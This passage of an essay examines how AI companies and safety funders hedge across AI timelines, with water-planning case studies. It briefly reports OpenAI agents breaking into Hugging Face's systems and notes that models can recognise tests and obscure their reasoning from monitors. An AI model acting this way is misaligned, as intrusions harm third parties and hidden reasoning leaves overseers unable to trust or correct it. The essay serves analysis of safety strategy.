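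In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and an assessment of the current models. The limitations it lists include two difficulties it had already described in 2023: models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and abilities may change suddenly with scale. Good results from today's models are reassuring about those models, but they can't rule out a pessimistic case that would appear only in stronger ones.

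Anthropic has also moved towards slowing down. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* refers to its chief executive's call for companies to pace AI development together, and the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. These steps resemble its 2023 plan for a nearly pessimistic future. They don't prove that Anthropic has changed its mind about the difficulty of alignment, because it had already said in 2023 that it might prefer slower progress.

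Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic is well suited to a future in which safety problems are difficult but its methods can solve them. If the problems are much harder than that, he expects a grim outcome for everyone. On this view, Anthropic's strategy still mainly covers the intermediate case.

### From an alignment deadline to an automation deadline

OpenAI's 2023 programme was the most specific of the three. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and the company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with Leike, who co-led the team, summarises the plan as building a trustworthy AI that can do alignment research about as well as a human, then using it to solve the rest of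 the problem.

OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade but was very unsure how fast AI would develop. It said this uncertainty was why it chose the harder target of aligning superintelligence instead of AGI. This choice prepared for AI that was more capable than expected but gave little protection if AI arrived early. The plan would also fail if AI became dangerous before it could be trusted to do research.

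OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when both of the team's leaders left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Six sources told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

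The promise was also vague. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Because the promise referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, the share would shrink as the company added more. If the total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total after three years.

Superalignment's end suggests that a programme aimed at a future danger is vulnerable when it competes with products for the same chips. Kahn's sources thought that only one of the team's leaders, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had enough influence inside the company to win that competition. The team's end is weak evidence about whether a four-year crash programme could have worked, because OpenAI never provided the resources for one.

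#### The goal for March 2028

OpenAI's current goal sounds similar, since it also involves an automated researcher. In an autumn 2025 livestream covered by The Information, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a system capable of more advanced research by March 2028.

| | Superalignment, 2023 | Present programme, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solve the alignment of superintelligence | Build an automated AI researcher |
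| Deadline | July 2027 | March 2028 |
| What the automated researcher works on | Alignment | AI development and alignment |
| If alignment falls behind | Publish findings that help others plan | Slow or stop development |

OpenAI's deadline now applies to a capability, with no matching date for solving alignment. OpenAI hopes that the automated researcher will help with alignment, but it admits in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly disagree with making automation the main aim, and see it as a way to speed up alignment research.

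OpenAI says it met the first target by September, with agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The next target requires much more independence, because the automated researcher would set its own research questions (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In the six months before the September report, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. A second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), still described the agents' performance as uneven.

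The plan depends on people being able to tell whether the automated researcher is trustworthy, and OpenAI's main method for this is becoming less reliable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains that OpenAI has mostly relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Training doesn't reward or punish that reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes new kinds of monitoring will help, but thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

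OpenAI has used its option to slow down at least once. In July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks while it improved security. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026).

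Restricting one model may do little to slow OpenAI, judging by the company's own data. In August, tighter security rules for Astra, a model with potentially critical hacking abilities, cut its share of the computing power OpenAI tracked by 59% in a week. Work on other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. A pause meant to give alignment research time to catch up would have to cover much more than the latest model, or move the freed computing power to safety work.

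### What the companies spend

How companies divide their resources could show whether they follow their agendas, but few figures are published and they are hard to compare. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development led by AI used about 12%.

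OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. This doesn't mean that OpenAI gives 20% of its total computing to safety. If the monitoring covered a quarter of OpenAI's computing, for example, it would add 5% to the original total.

Anthropic's 6% is well above the 1% minimum for safety in *AI 2040*'s Plan D, a race at nearly full speed. But it covers only one week, and computing power is an incomplete measure because a team that writes tests or studies policy may need many people and few chips. The figure also doesn't show how much work was meant for an easy, intermediate or pessimistic future, so outsiders can't tell whether the budget ever reflected the 2023 portfolio.

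People also disagree about what counts as safety. *What just happened?*, an essay from August 2026, argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies advance AI so much that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Pachocki calls it key to the first AI assistants, and Anthropic counted it as safety research in 2023 but acknowledged that others disagreed. A share labelled "safety" may therefore include work that a company would have paid for anyway to improve its products.

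### How much weight the companies' choices deserve

All three companies concentrate on methods they can try on current models and expect AI to help supervise or improve later AI. None of their agendas assigns separate staff and money to each future. This agreement would be fairly good evidence for a single agenda if the companies had reached it independently, but they sell similar products, compete with one another and share some of their history. Several of Anthropic's founders, for instance, led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI.

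The companies also have commercial reasons to prefer this kind of work. Better oversight makes this year's model more useful to customers, whereas agent foundations may never produce anything to sell. Believing in short timelines also suits them because it makes staying at the frontier seem urgent. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on automated research because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Commercial pressure is growing at Anthropic, which *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a $1 trillion public company that is losing the allies who helped build it.

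Choices that cost a company money are better evidence of what it believes. OpenAI delayed training and says it won't charge customers for the extra monitoring. These decisions suggest that it takes the danger from current models seriously, though it made them after a public security failure. They reveal much less about how it would divide resources between preparing for an early AGI and a late one.

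Even a company with no interest in profit would probably concentrate on current models, because it can study and change them in ways that outsiders can't. Delaney's advice that staff at leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines assumes that other people will cover longer ones. Shah and colleagues similarly defend anytime safeguards as the main approach for a leading AI developer, while also recommending research that takes longer to produce results. If universities and donors copied the companies' priorities, hardly anyone would do that research.

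## What funders' portfolios do

Donors now have far more money to spend, and they could pay for the slow research that AI companies have little commercial reason to do. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share drops from over 70% to a little over half, mainly because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and the new OpenAI Foundation are growing quickly. These figures are rough and count some money twice, since funders give to one another.

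The table shows the growth at three of the funders. Its data come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for the smallest fund, the bulletin.

| Funder and type of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | Over $1B expected |
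| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30M | $65M | Over $150M so far |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund: all causes | $24M | $35M | $20–40M planned |
| Long-Term Future Fund: mostly AI risk | – | About $3M | Closing |

Technical safety research has grown faster than any other part of Coefficient Giving's total. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), this funding rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year, and the 2025 money paid for over 200 grants. If the totals in the table include all of this funding, the technical share rose from 27% to 45%.

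These categories are subjects, and most funders also organise their calls for proposals by subject. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with about £15 million, sorts alignment research by discipline, from complexity theory to cognitive science. A project in complexity theory might take ten years or be ready for use next year, so it is hard to tell from a budget divided by subject which futures a funder is preparing for.

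### One team for short timelines

Coefficient Giving describes its AI teams as thematic and says they hedge across timelines, except for one that Claire Zabel started in 2025. That team looks for and sets up projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. Coefficient Giving has no matching team for long timelines.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says in a letter that the organization is spreading its bets and supporting work that seems good across many futures. This combines a portfolio (the spread of bets) with a robust agenda (the work that is good in many futures). Berger adds that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well.

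Its leaders have said that their timelines shortened, but have not given dates or probabilities. Berger spent several years half expecting progress to slow down, and now sees continued fast progress as the default. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking also expects transformative AI sooner than before, partly because of AI companies' revenue and the rise of coding agents, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. Without dates or probabilities, outsiders cannot compare the budget with what the allocation rule would recommend.

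In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving might not dramatically increase its AI funding that year, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could absorb more money later. By the autumn, that funding was on track to nearly triple, and commitments in August alone slightly exceeded those for all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money, so the increase may not be only an adaptive response to shorter timelines. It also increased its giving to global health, where AI timelines matter much less. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, citing expected growth in future funding. Faster spending is therefore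 weak evidence of what a funder believes about AI.

The largest new grants mix quick and slow work:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research under Geoffrey Irving
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned
- $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress
- an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety

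The length of a grant doesn't show when the work will produce results. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with about 100 fellows, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. A funder who insisted on results within two years might have turned the project down, though Berger chose this example because it succeeded.

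### Dividing money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving also divides its overall budget, which includes global health and farm animals, among what it calls worldviews. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, set out this approach in 2016. A worldview is a set of beliefs about values, facts and methods that are hard to separate. Someone with one worldview might care mainly about people alive today and trust only well-measured results, while someone with another might give great weight to future generations and accept more speculative arguments. Worldview diversification means putting substantial resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible, even if funding one of them would do far more good by that worldview's own standards.

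Karnofsky gave several reasons for dividing money among worldviews. Returns diminish within each worldview, so the best opportunities in a neglected one may do more good than further grants in a favoured one. People with different worldviews might all agree to share the money if they bargained before knowing which worldview would have the best opportunities. A funder that works in many areas also learns more, can expand in any of them later and can advise donors with different values.

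Worldview diversification applies only partly to AI timelines. Whether AI will automate research by 2028 is a question of fact, so a funder can estimate a probability and divide the money accordingly. The idea adds a reason to split the money when people also disagree about values or what counts as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject expected-value calculations for AI risk, while Cotton-Barratt relies on them.

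Someone who maximises expected value would reply that diminishing returns already justify dividing the money to some extent, and that dividing it further sacrifices good results. The shares are also arbitrary. A funder with one long-term and one near-term worldview might give each half the money. If it then split the near-term worldview into one for people and one for animals, equal shares would cut the long-term budget to a third of the total, even though the funder's beliefs hadn't changed.

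Separate budgets can also miss deals that would be better for both sides. In the invented example, if the money is split equally between a worldview in which the short future is certain and one in which the long future is, half goes to Sprint and half to Build. Together these score 3 in the short future and 4.5 in the long one. Pooling the money and spending 80% on General and 20% on Build would score 3.2 and 4.8. That is better under both worldviews, but neither budget can achieve it alone.

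### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its money among people who disagree. It recommends grants mainly to Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, through what it calls the S-Process (for "Simulation Process"):

1. Several recommenders study the applications. For each applicant, they enter a function that shows how much good each further dollar would do.
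2. An algorithm takes turns between the recommenders. At each turn, it gives some money to the applicant that the recommender values most at that point.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements, revise their functions and run the simulation again.
4. Tallinn enters similar functions for how far to defer to each recommender, and can adjust the final amounts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, so the grants don't represent the recommenders' average opinion (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

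That choice can determine whether a robust agenda or scenario-specific strategies get funded. In the invented example, a recommender who is certain of the short future would fund Sprint, and one who is certain of the long future would fund Build. General is nobody's favourite, so it would get nothing. If SFF instead scaled each recommender's scores so that their favourite counted as 1, then averaged them, General would come first with the recommenders' beliefs unchanged. It would score 0.58, ahead of Sprint with 0.56 and Build with 0.50.

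The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now uses a little of each method. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduces a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated recommender that averages the functions of the twelve real recommenders. It directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total. FAR AI, which does technical safety research, received almost three-quarters of its $919,000 from the simulated recommender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a global halt, received nothing from it, but 97% of MIRI's $1.6 million came from three recommenders on a track devoted to freedom.

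Those three directed $14 million between them, although SFF had planned only $2–4 million for their track. The six on the main track directed $15 million. So the result depends heavily on whom Tallinn invites and trusts. A $667,000 grant went to Ovelle Bio, a company that aims to grow human eggs from stem cells. The list marks it with two asterisks, which SFF has used to show that two recommenders publicly opposed a grant.

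### Sorting grants by when they pay off

SFF's 2025 list has 88 entries and almost always gives the purpose as "general support". To estimate when the money might pay off, we have to look at what each recipient mainly does. The 25 grants of at least $500,000 make up two-thirds of the money, and three rules cover most of them:

- **Under two years:** testing models, forecasting, public demonstrations, journalism, screening DNA orders and campaigning on current bills.
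- **Two to five years:** policy research, applied technical research, fellowships for people who are already researchers, community infrastructure and campaigns for an international agreement.
- **Over five years:** basic theory and early-stage biotechnology.

| Type of work | Under 2 years | 2–5 years | Over 5 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research and advocacy | $2.9M | $6.0M | – | $8.9M |
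| Technical research and evaluation | $0.5M | $1.9M | $1.3M | $3.8M |
| Biology | $1.5M | $0.8M | $0.7M | $2.9M |
| Forecasting | $2.8M | – | – | $2.8M |
| Demonstrations and journalism | $2.5M | – | – | $2.5M |
| Community infrastructure | – | $1.3M | – | $1.3M |
| Unclear | – | – | – | $0.6M |
| **All 25 grants** | **$10.3M** | **$10.0M** | **$2.0M** | **$22.8M** |

(Rounding makes some rows and columns differ slightly from their totals.)

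Only 9% of this money went to work that needs more than five years. The recipients were Ovelle Bio, Sam Eisenstat's research programme on the mathematics of agents, and a group that studies complex systems of humans and AI.

A grant depends on a scenario if it would lose most of its value if one feature of the future turned out differently. The three slow grants depend on AI coming late. MIRI's grant depends on governments being willing to stop AI development, and the AI Futures Project's grant depends on AI coming fairly soon. These five grants make up 25% of the money.

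Several of these judgements could easily go the other way:

- The AI Futures Project received the largest grant, $2 million. It revises its forecasts often and has since written a plan that runs to 2040, so its work might also help if AI comes late. Without it, the share that depends on a scenario falls to 16%.
- Three advocacy groups need lawmakers who are willing to act, but they also try to make lawmakers more willing. Counting them as dependent on a scenario raises the share to 37%.
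- Principles of Intelligence brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, and Lightcone Infrastructure runs an online forum and a conference venue. If both need more than five years, the slow share rises from 9% to 19%.
- Medronho received $564,000, and its entry on the list doesn't describe its work.

Counting only large grants also misses some slow research. At least ten smaller grants went to mathematical or conceptual theory or to life extension. Including them brings the slow share of the whole round to at least 11%.

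Even with these changes, most of the money went to work that could produce results within five years and doesn't depend on one scenario. SFF's grants therefore look more like General than like a mixture of Sprint and Build, although its process favours individual enthusiasm over average ratings. General support grants also let recipients change direction without asking permission, which gives SFF some of the flexibility of an adaptive plan, though it lacks the signposts such a plan would have.

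The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has made clearer bets on particular futures outside its main round. In 2024 it ran a $4.1 million round for devices in AI chips that could help verify or enforce rules on how people use the chips. These devices would be most valuable if governments agreed to limit AI. In 2026 SFF set aside $2–4 million for human self-enhancement, partly so that people could keep pace with AI. That seems likely to work only if AI develops slowly.

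### What a mixed portfolio proves

A funder can end up with a mixed portfolio without choosing one. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave small grants to individuals and new projects, made over 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. The mix depended on who applied and on the law. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a fund manager admits that what the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, could handle shaped which grants to consider. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to political advocacy were especially difficult.

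The managers are closing the fund because they see better uses for their time and other donors now cover much of the same ground. They plan to distribute about $2.8 million themselves, mainly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, and give $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor expects most of its grants to stay below $150,000. Its founders consider the next 12–18 months especially important because they want enough organisations to exist before a large increase in funding arrives. They cite an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending.

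Staff shortages also shape what funders support. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but rely on a tiny number of advisers. A funder that hires an expert on biosecurity before an expert on China will probably make more biosecurity grants, however soon it expects advanced AI. Coefficient Giving has moved staff from an open call on AI governance to working on gaps they identify themselves, which should make its portfolio depend less on who applies.

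The best evidence of a deliberate hedge comes from Coefficient Giving, which has announced one and created a team for short timelines. SFF's mixture comes more from its choice of recommenders and its algorithm. The two funders are not fully independent, because Moskovitz and Tallinn both fund the first round of Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-Process and expects to give away $15–25 million. Any similarity between their portfolios is therefore only weak support for the strategy behind them.

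Rejected applications would reveal more than grants about whether a funder divides its budget by scenario. A funder would be doing so if it turned down an excellent project because the scenario it addressed already had enough money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes part of the information an outsider would need to check this. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shows donors what SFF's recommenders would fund next, beyond Tallinn's budget.

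### Investing for the futures that need the most money

Funders also have to invest the money they haven't spent. Mission hedging means holding investments that pay most in the futures where money is most needed. A donor who thinks fast AI progress makes safety work more valuable might buy shares in AI companies. If progress is fast, the shares should rise just when the donor needs more money.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. An ordinary portfolio that grows by 10% either way produces an average of 2.20 units for each dollar invested. A hedge that gains 30% if progress is fast and loses 20% if it is slow grows by only 5% on average but produces 2.35 units.

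This advantage depends on how closely the hedge follows AI progress. With a correlation of 0.3, the hedge would gain in only 65% of the fast futures and in 35% of the slow ones. It would then produce about 2.18 units, slightly less than the ordinary portfolio.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* estimates that a simple hedge could achieve a correlation of 0.3 at best. Across industries, the average correlation between revenue and share returns was 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after subtracting overall market returns. Shares in chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, hardly better than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Under most of the assumptions tested, a donor did better with a diversified portfolio and some borrowing.

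These estimates use data from 2022 and earlier, when AI was a small part of the business of companies like Google. AI company shares may follow AI progress more closely now, but their prices also respond to interest rates, competition and investors' moods. *Most donors get risk wrong* notes that chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in one month.

The analysis also acknowledges that it has little basis for its central assumption, that money becomes more valuable as AI progress speeds up. In another version, wealth grows until transformative AI arrives, and each additional dollar spent adds less to the chance of solving alignment. That version did not favour mission hedging under any reasonable inputs. Someone who thinks safety work is almost hopeless if AI comes fast should even do the reverse and hold investments that pay off if progress is slow.

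Investment gains may also come too late. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* argues against investing in AI now to give more later, because by then either humanity will have lost or funding will be plentiful. In a takeoff of a few months, a charity could receive a large donation and have no time to hire anyone.

AI safety may already have a large, unplanned mission hedge. Much of the money funders expect will come from people who work at AI companies, and their wealth rises and falls with the value of those companies. An organisation that relies on these donors will already have more to spend if the companies prosper, and buying AI shares would increase its losses if they crash. *Most donors get risk wrong* advises large donors to take less risk with their wealth and more with their grants. For many of them, that would mean selling some AI shares and funding more speculative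 projects.

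## How such plans have fared in other fields

AI companies and funders haven't followed any one design for long enough to show how well it works. Water and flood planners adopted robust and adaptive planning more than a decade ago, for projects that take decades to build, and some of their plans have now been through full reviews.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and over 4.5 million acres of farmland in the south-western United States. A 1922 agreement divides 15 million acre-feet of its water a year among seven states, and a later treaty promises Mexico 1.5 million more. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Demand is growing, and in many projections the river will carry much less water than it used to.

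In 2010 the Colorado River states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began a study of how to manage the river until 2060. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019), a book chapter on the method, describes the study. The planners combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating assumptions, which gave 23,508 futures. They used the Bureau's planning model to simulate each future month by month. They then checked whether enough water reached the downstream states and whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

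Existing management failed in many of these futures. The downstream states were at risk if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Planners can measure both figures. Such conditions had also occurred in the historical record, so nobody could dismiss them as a quirk of the climate models.

The study compared four packages of measures such as desalination, reusing waste water and helping farms and cities use less water. One was designed for reliability and another for the environment. A third included every measure from both, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. When supply declined, the reliability package and the all-inclusive one did most to keep Lake Mead from falling too low, at a cost of $5.5–7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost about $5 billion a year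 and did less well. The package of shared measures limited costs and was the easiest to agree on, but it had less potential to prevent shortages. AI safety plans built only from points of agreement could have the same weakness.

All four packages were adaptive. Each year in the simulation, a manager checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the past five years. If these dropped below set thresholds, the manager started the next measure on a ranked list.

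In a follow-up study, Bloom (2015) tried five versions of the all-inclusive package with different thresholds and compared them with the fixed strategies of changing nothing and doing everything at once. Changing nothing had the highest regret in dry futures, and doing everything at once had the highest in wet ones. The adaptive versions were more balanced, but none was best in every future. Thresholds that triggered action sooner prevented more shortages but could cost more.

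Bloom also simulated how quickly a planner would learn which future was unfolding. In 2012 the planner gives a 50% chance to a declining supply, 25% to a severely declining one and 25% to everything else. The simulated supply does decline severely, but flows stay near the historical average until 2020. By 2040, after 28 years of accurate measurements, the planner has ruled out "everything else" but still isn't certain that the decline is severe.

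Bloom's illustrative plan therefore has the states act before they are certain about the future. In a future resembling recent conditions, they would find 2.1 million acre-feet a year of extra supply or savings by 2030, then review the evidence. If it pointed to a severe decline, they would need more than 3.6 million in the following decade. Bloom also found that once the chance of a severe decline reached about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough. The states would then need bigger changes, such as water markets or new technology.

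The states went ahead with the measures that had the least regret. Bloom's plan remained an example of what they could do next. According to the chapter, real triggers would probably prompt a formal review instead of automatic spending. The drought turned out to be unexpectedly long and severe, according to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022). The earlier study had included dry futures that a single forecast might have missed, but nobody can say how much more water the states have because of it.

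### The Thames Estuary

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan protects London and the land downstream against tidal floods. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. The area now has 1.42 million residents and £321 billion worth of homes. Its defences include the Thames Barrier, which closes against storm tides, and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments.

The plan fixes how high each defence must eventually be but lets the dates move. The Agency checks a set of indicators every five years, including sea level, barrier closures and the condition of the walls, and reviews the whole plan every ten. The first full review, which finished in 2023, changed several of the dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* show:

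| Work | Date in the 2012 plan | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Finish that work and raise the downstream defences again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise the upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The monitoring itself gave little reason to move them. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) found that the sea at Southend had risen by about 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, much faster than the average since 1911 but close to the original plan's projection. It found no statistically significant increase in the number of barrier closures.

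The case for raising the upstream walls earlier came mainly from new science. The Agency switched to the highest of the national sea-level projections published in 2018, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. It also raised its estimate of the present level of ordinary spring high tides. Under these changes, the barrier would sooner have to close more than 50 times a year on average, which would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream let the Agency leave the barrier open on more high tides.

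The Agency changed the date for deciding the barrier's future to allow enough time for planning and approval. It also found that it needed 10–15 years to plan the first downstream upgrades, instead of five. An AI safety plan could go wrong in the same way if its planners tracked capabilities carefully but guessed how long their own response would take.

A signpost can also mislead over a short period. In most years the barrier closed five times or fewer, but in the year to mid-2014 it closed 50 times. Someone who applied the 50-closure limit to a single year would have rushed to raise the walls decades early. The Agency avoided this by using a long-term average. Monitoring did find one early problem, which was that the share of walls and embankments in the required condition had slipped from 98.6% to 97.5% in about five years. This was just below the 98% target, and the Agency gave the substandard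 ones priority for repair.

The 2012 plan favoured two ways of replacing or upgrading the barrier, but the review found that the costs and benefits of the options had become much closer, and seven options now remain open until 2040. The drawback of keeping them open is that the Agency needs rights to land for all seven until it chooses one, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

The reviews have continued, and the Agency added a summary of its 15-year monitoring to the plan's website in August 2026. The plan has shown that an organisation can revise its dates in public without abandoning its aims. But the first big deadline is still 14 years away, so it's too early to know whether the plan will protect London better, or more cheaply, than a fixed schedule would have.

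### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme is the Netherlands' national programme for flood safety, fresh water and land use, and it has its own commissioner and fund. Its planners use scenarios that combine changes in the climate with changes in society and the economy. According to the programme's *The approach*, they reassess the main decisions and regional strategies every six years. The first review led to updated versions of both in 2021.

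The second review was much more critical. When Delta Commissioner Co Verdaas presented it in September 2026, he said that continuing on the current course was not an option (HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from a regional water authority). The review identifies which existing choices still hold, which need adjusting and where the country should prepare alternatives. The need for faster action was only partly a surprise, since the Delta Programme had already reported that more dikes needed upgrading than expected, and the commissioner did not think the fund was large enough.

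The review served its purpose by warning ministers plainly that their present efforts were inadequate. Yet after two reviews the country was still moving too slowly, even though it is rich, has centuries of experience of flooding and has a programme designed to adapt. Regular reviews don't guarantee the money or staff to act on them.

### Comparing the methods

Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, applied both methods to the same imaginary stretch of the Rhine delta. They concluded that the two work best together, with Robust Decision Making used to find the conditions in which a plan would fail and adaptive pathways used to deal with those failures over time. They also warned that Robust Decision Making leaves analysts with many choices and little guidance, so the result can depend on the choices they make. All three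 had helped develop adaptive pathways, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Different measures of robustness sometimes rank the same options differently, so the choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of method. McPhail and colleagues (2018) examined why in *Robustness Metrics*. They studied Adelaide's water supply, a regulated lake in Italy and flood protection on an imaginary part of the Rhine. They traced the disagreements to three features: whether a measure uses regret or absolute results, how much weight it gives to bad futures, and whether it rewards good results or consistent ones. The disagreement between maximin and minimax regret in the invented example is therefore a familiar problem in real planning.

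One response, developed for reservoir rules on the Colorado River, is to show people how each measure ranks the options before they choose a measure. This helps those who don't know in advance how cautious they want to be. But it also makes it easier for people to pick the measure that favours the option they already liked. An AI safety funder could guard against this by writing down its standard before seeing the rankings and recording any later change.

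Scenario planning can also change experts' preferences. Phadnis and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, ran field experiments with professionals instead of students. After working through a scenario, the experts viewed an investment more or less favorably depending on how it fared in that scenario. Using several scenarios also made them more inclined to choose flexible options. The experiments couldn't show whether the new preferences were wiser. They also suggest a risk for AI safety. If every scenario in a workshop has AI research automated by 2028, participants may leave with more faith in short-timeline projects even though they have learned nothing new about timelines.

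There is no evidence yet that these methods produce better outcomes. The Colorado study runs to 2060 and the Thames plan to 2100, and neither has a comparison group that faced the same conditions with an ordinary plan. The cases do offer evidence of a better process. Planners found weaknesses they could describe precisely, considered more futures and changed their dates for stated reasons. A stronger test would follow many similar water authorities, some using these methods and some not, through the same droughts.

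### Whether the methods transfer to AI

These successes depended on a trusted model, slow change, repeated reviews and errors that people could survive. AI safety doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, though it comes closest on repeated reviews.

The Colorado planners could use a model that the Bureau already relied on for long-term planning. AI safety has models that forecast dates, but none that can reliably score strategies. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as climate models are tested, but such testing would improve only the estimates of dates.

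The Thames review took just over two years to go from monitoring report to updated plan. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 150-fold in that time, and about 100,000-fold in the five years between rounds of Thames monitoring. Sarma and colleagues say that even annual assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, an approach closer to financial trading than to the usual practice in technology forecasting.

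The time left after a forecast changes matters even more than the pace of change. When the Agency brought its upstream deadline forward by 15 years, it still had 27 years to do the work, so a planner could adapt by starting sooner. When Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder to November 2027, only 15 months were left, so any work that takes two years would finish after the forecast date even if it started immediately.

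Reviews of AI progress, such as forecasters' updates and Anthropic's risk reports, are frequent enough in principle. But AI has no signpost as durable as the Southend tide gauge, whose readings researchers can compare across more than a century. Leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

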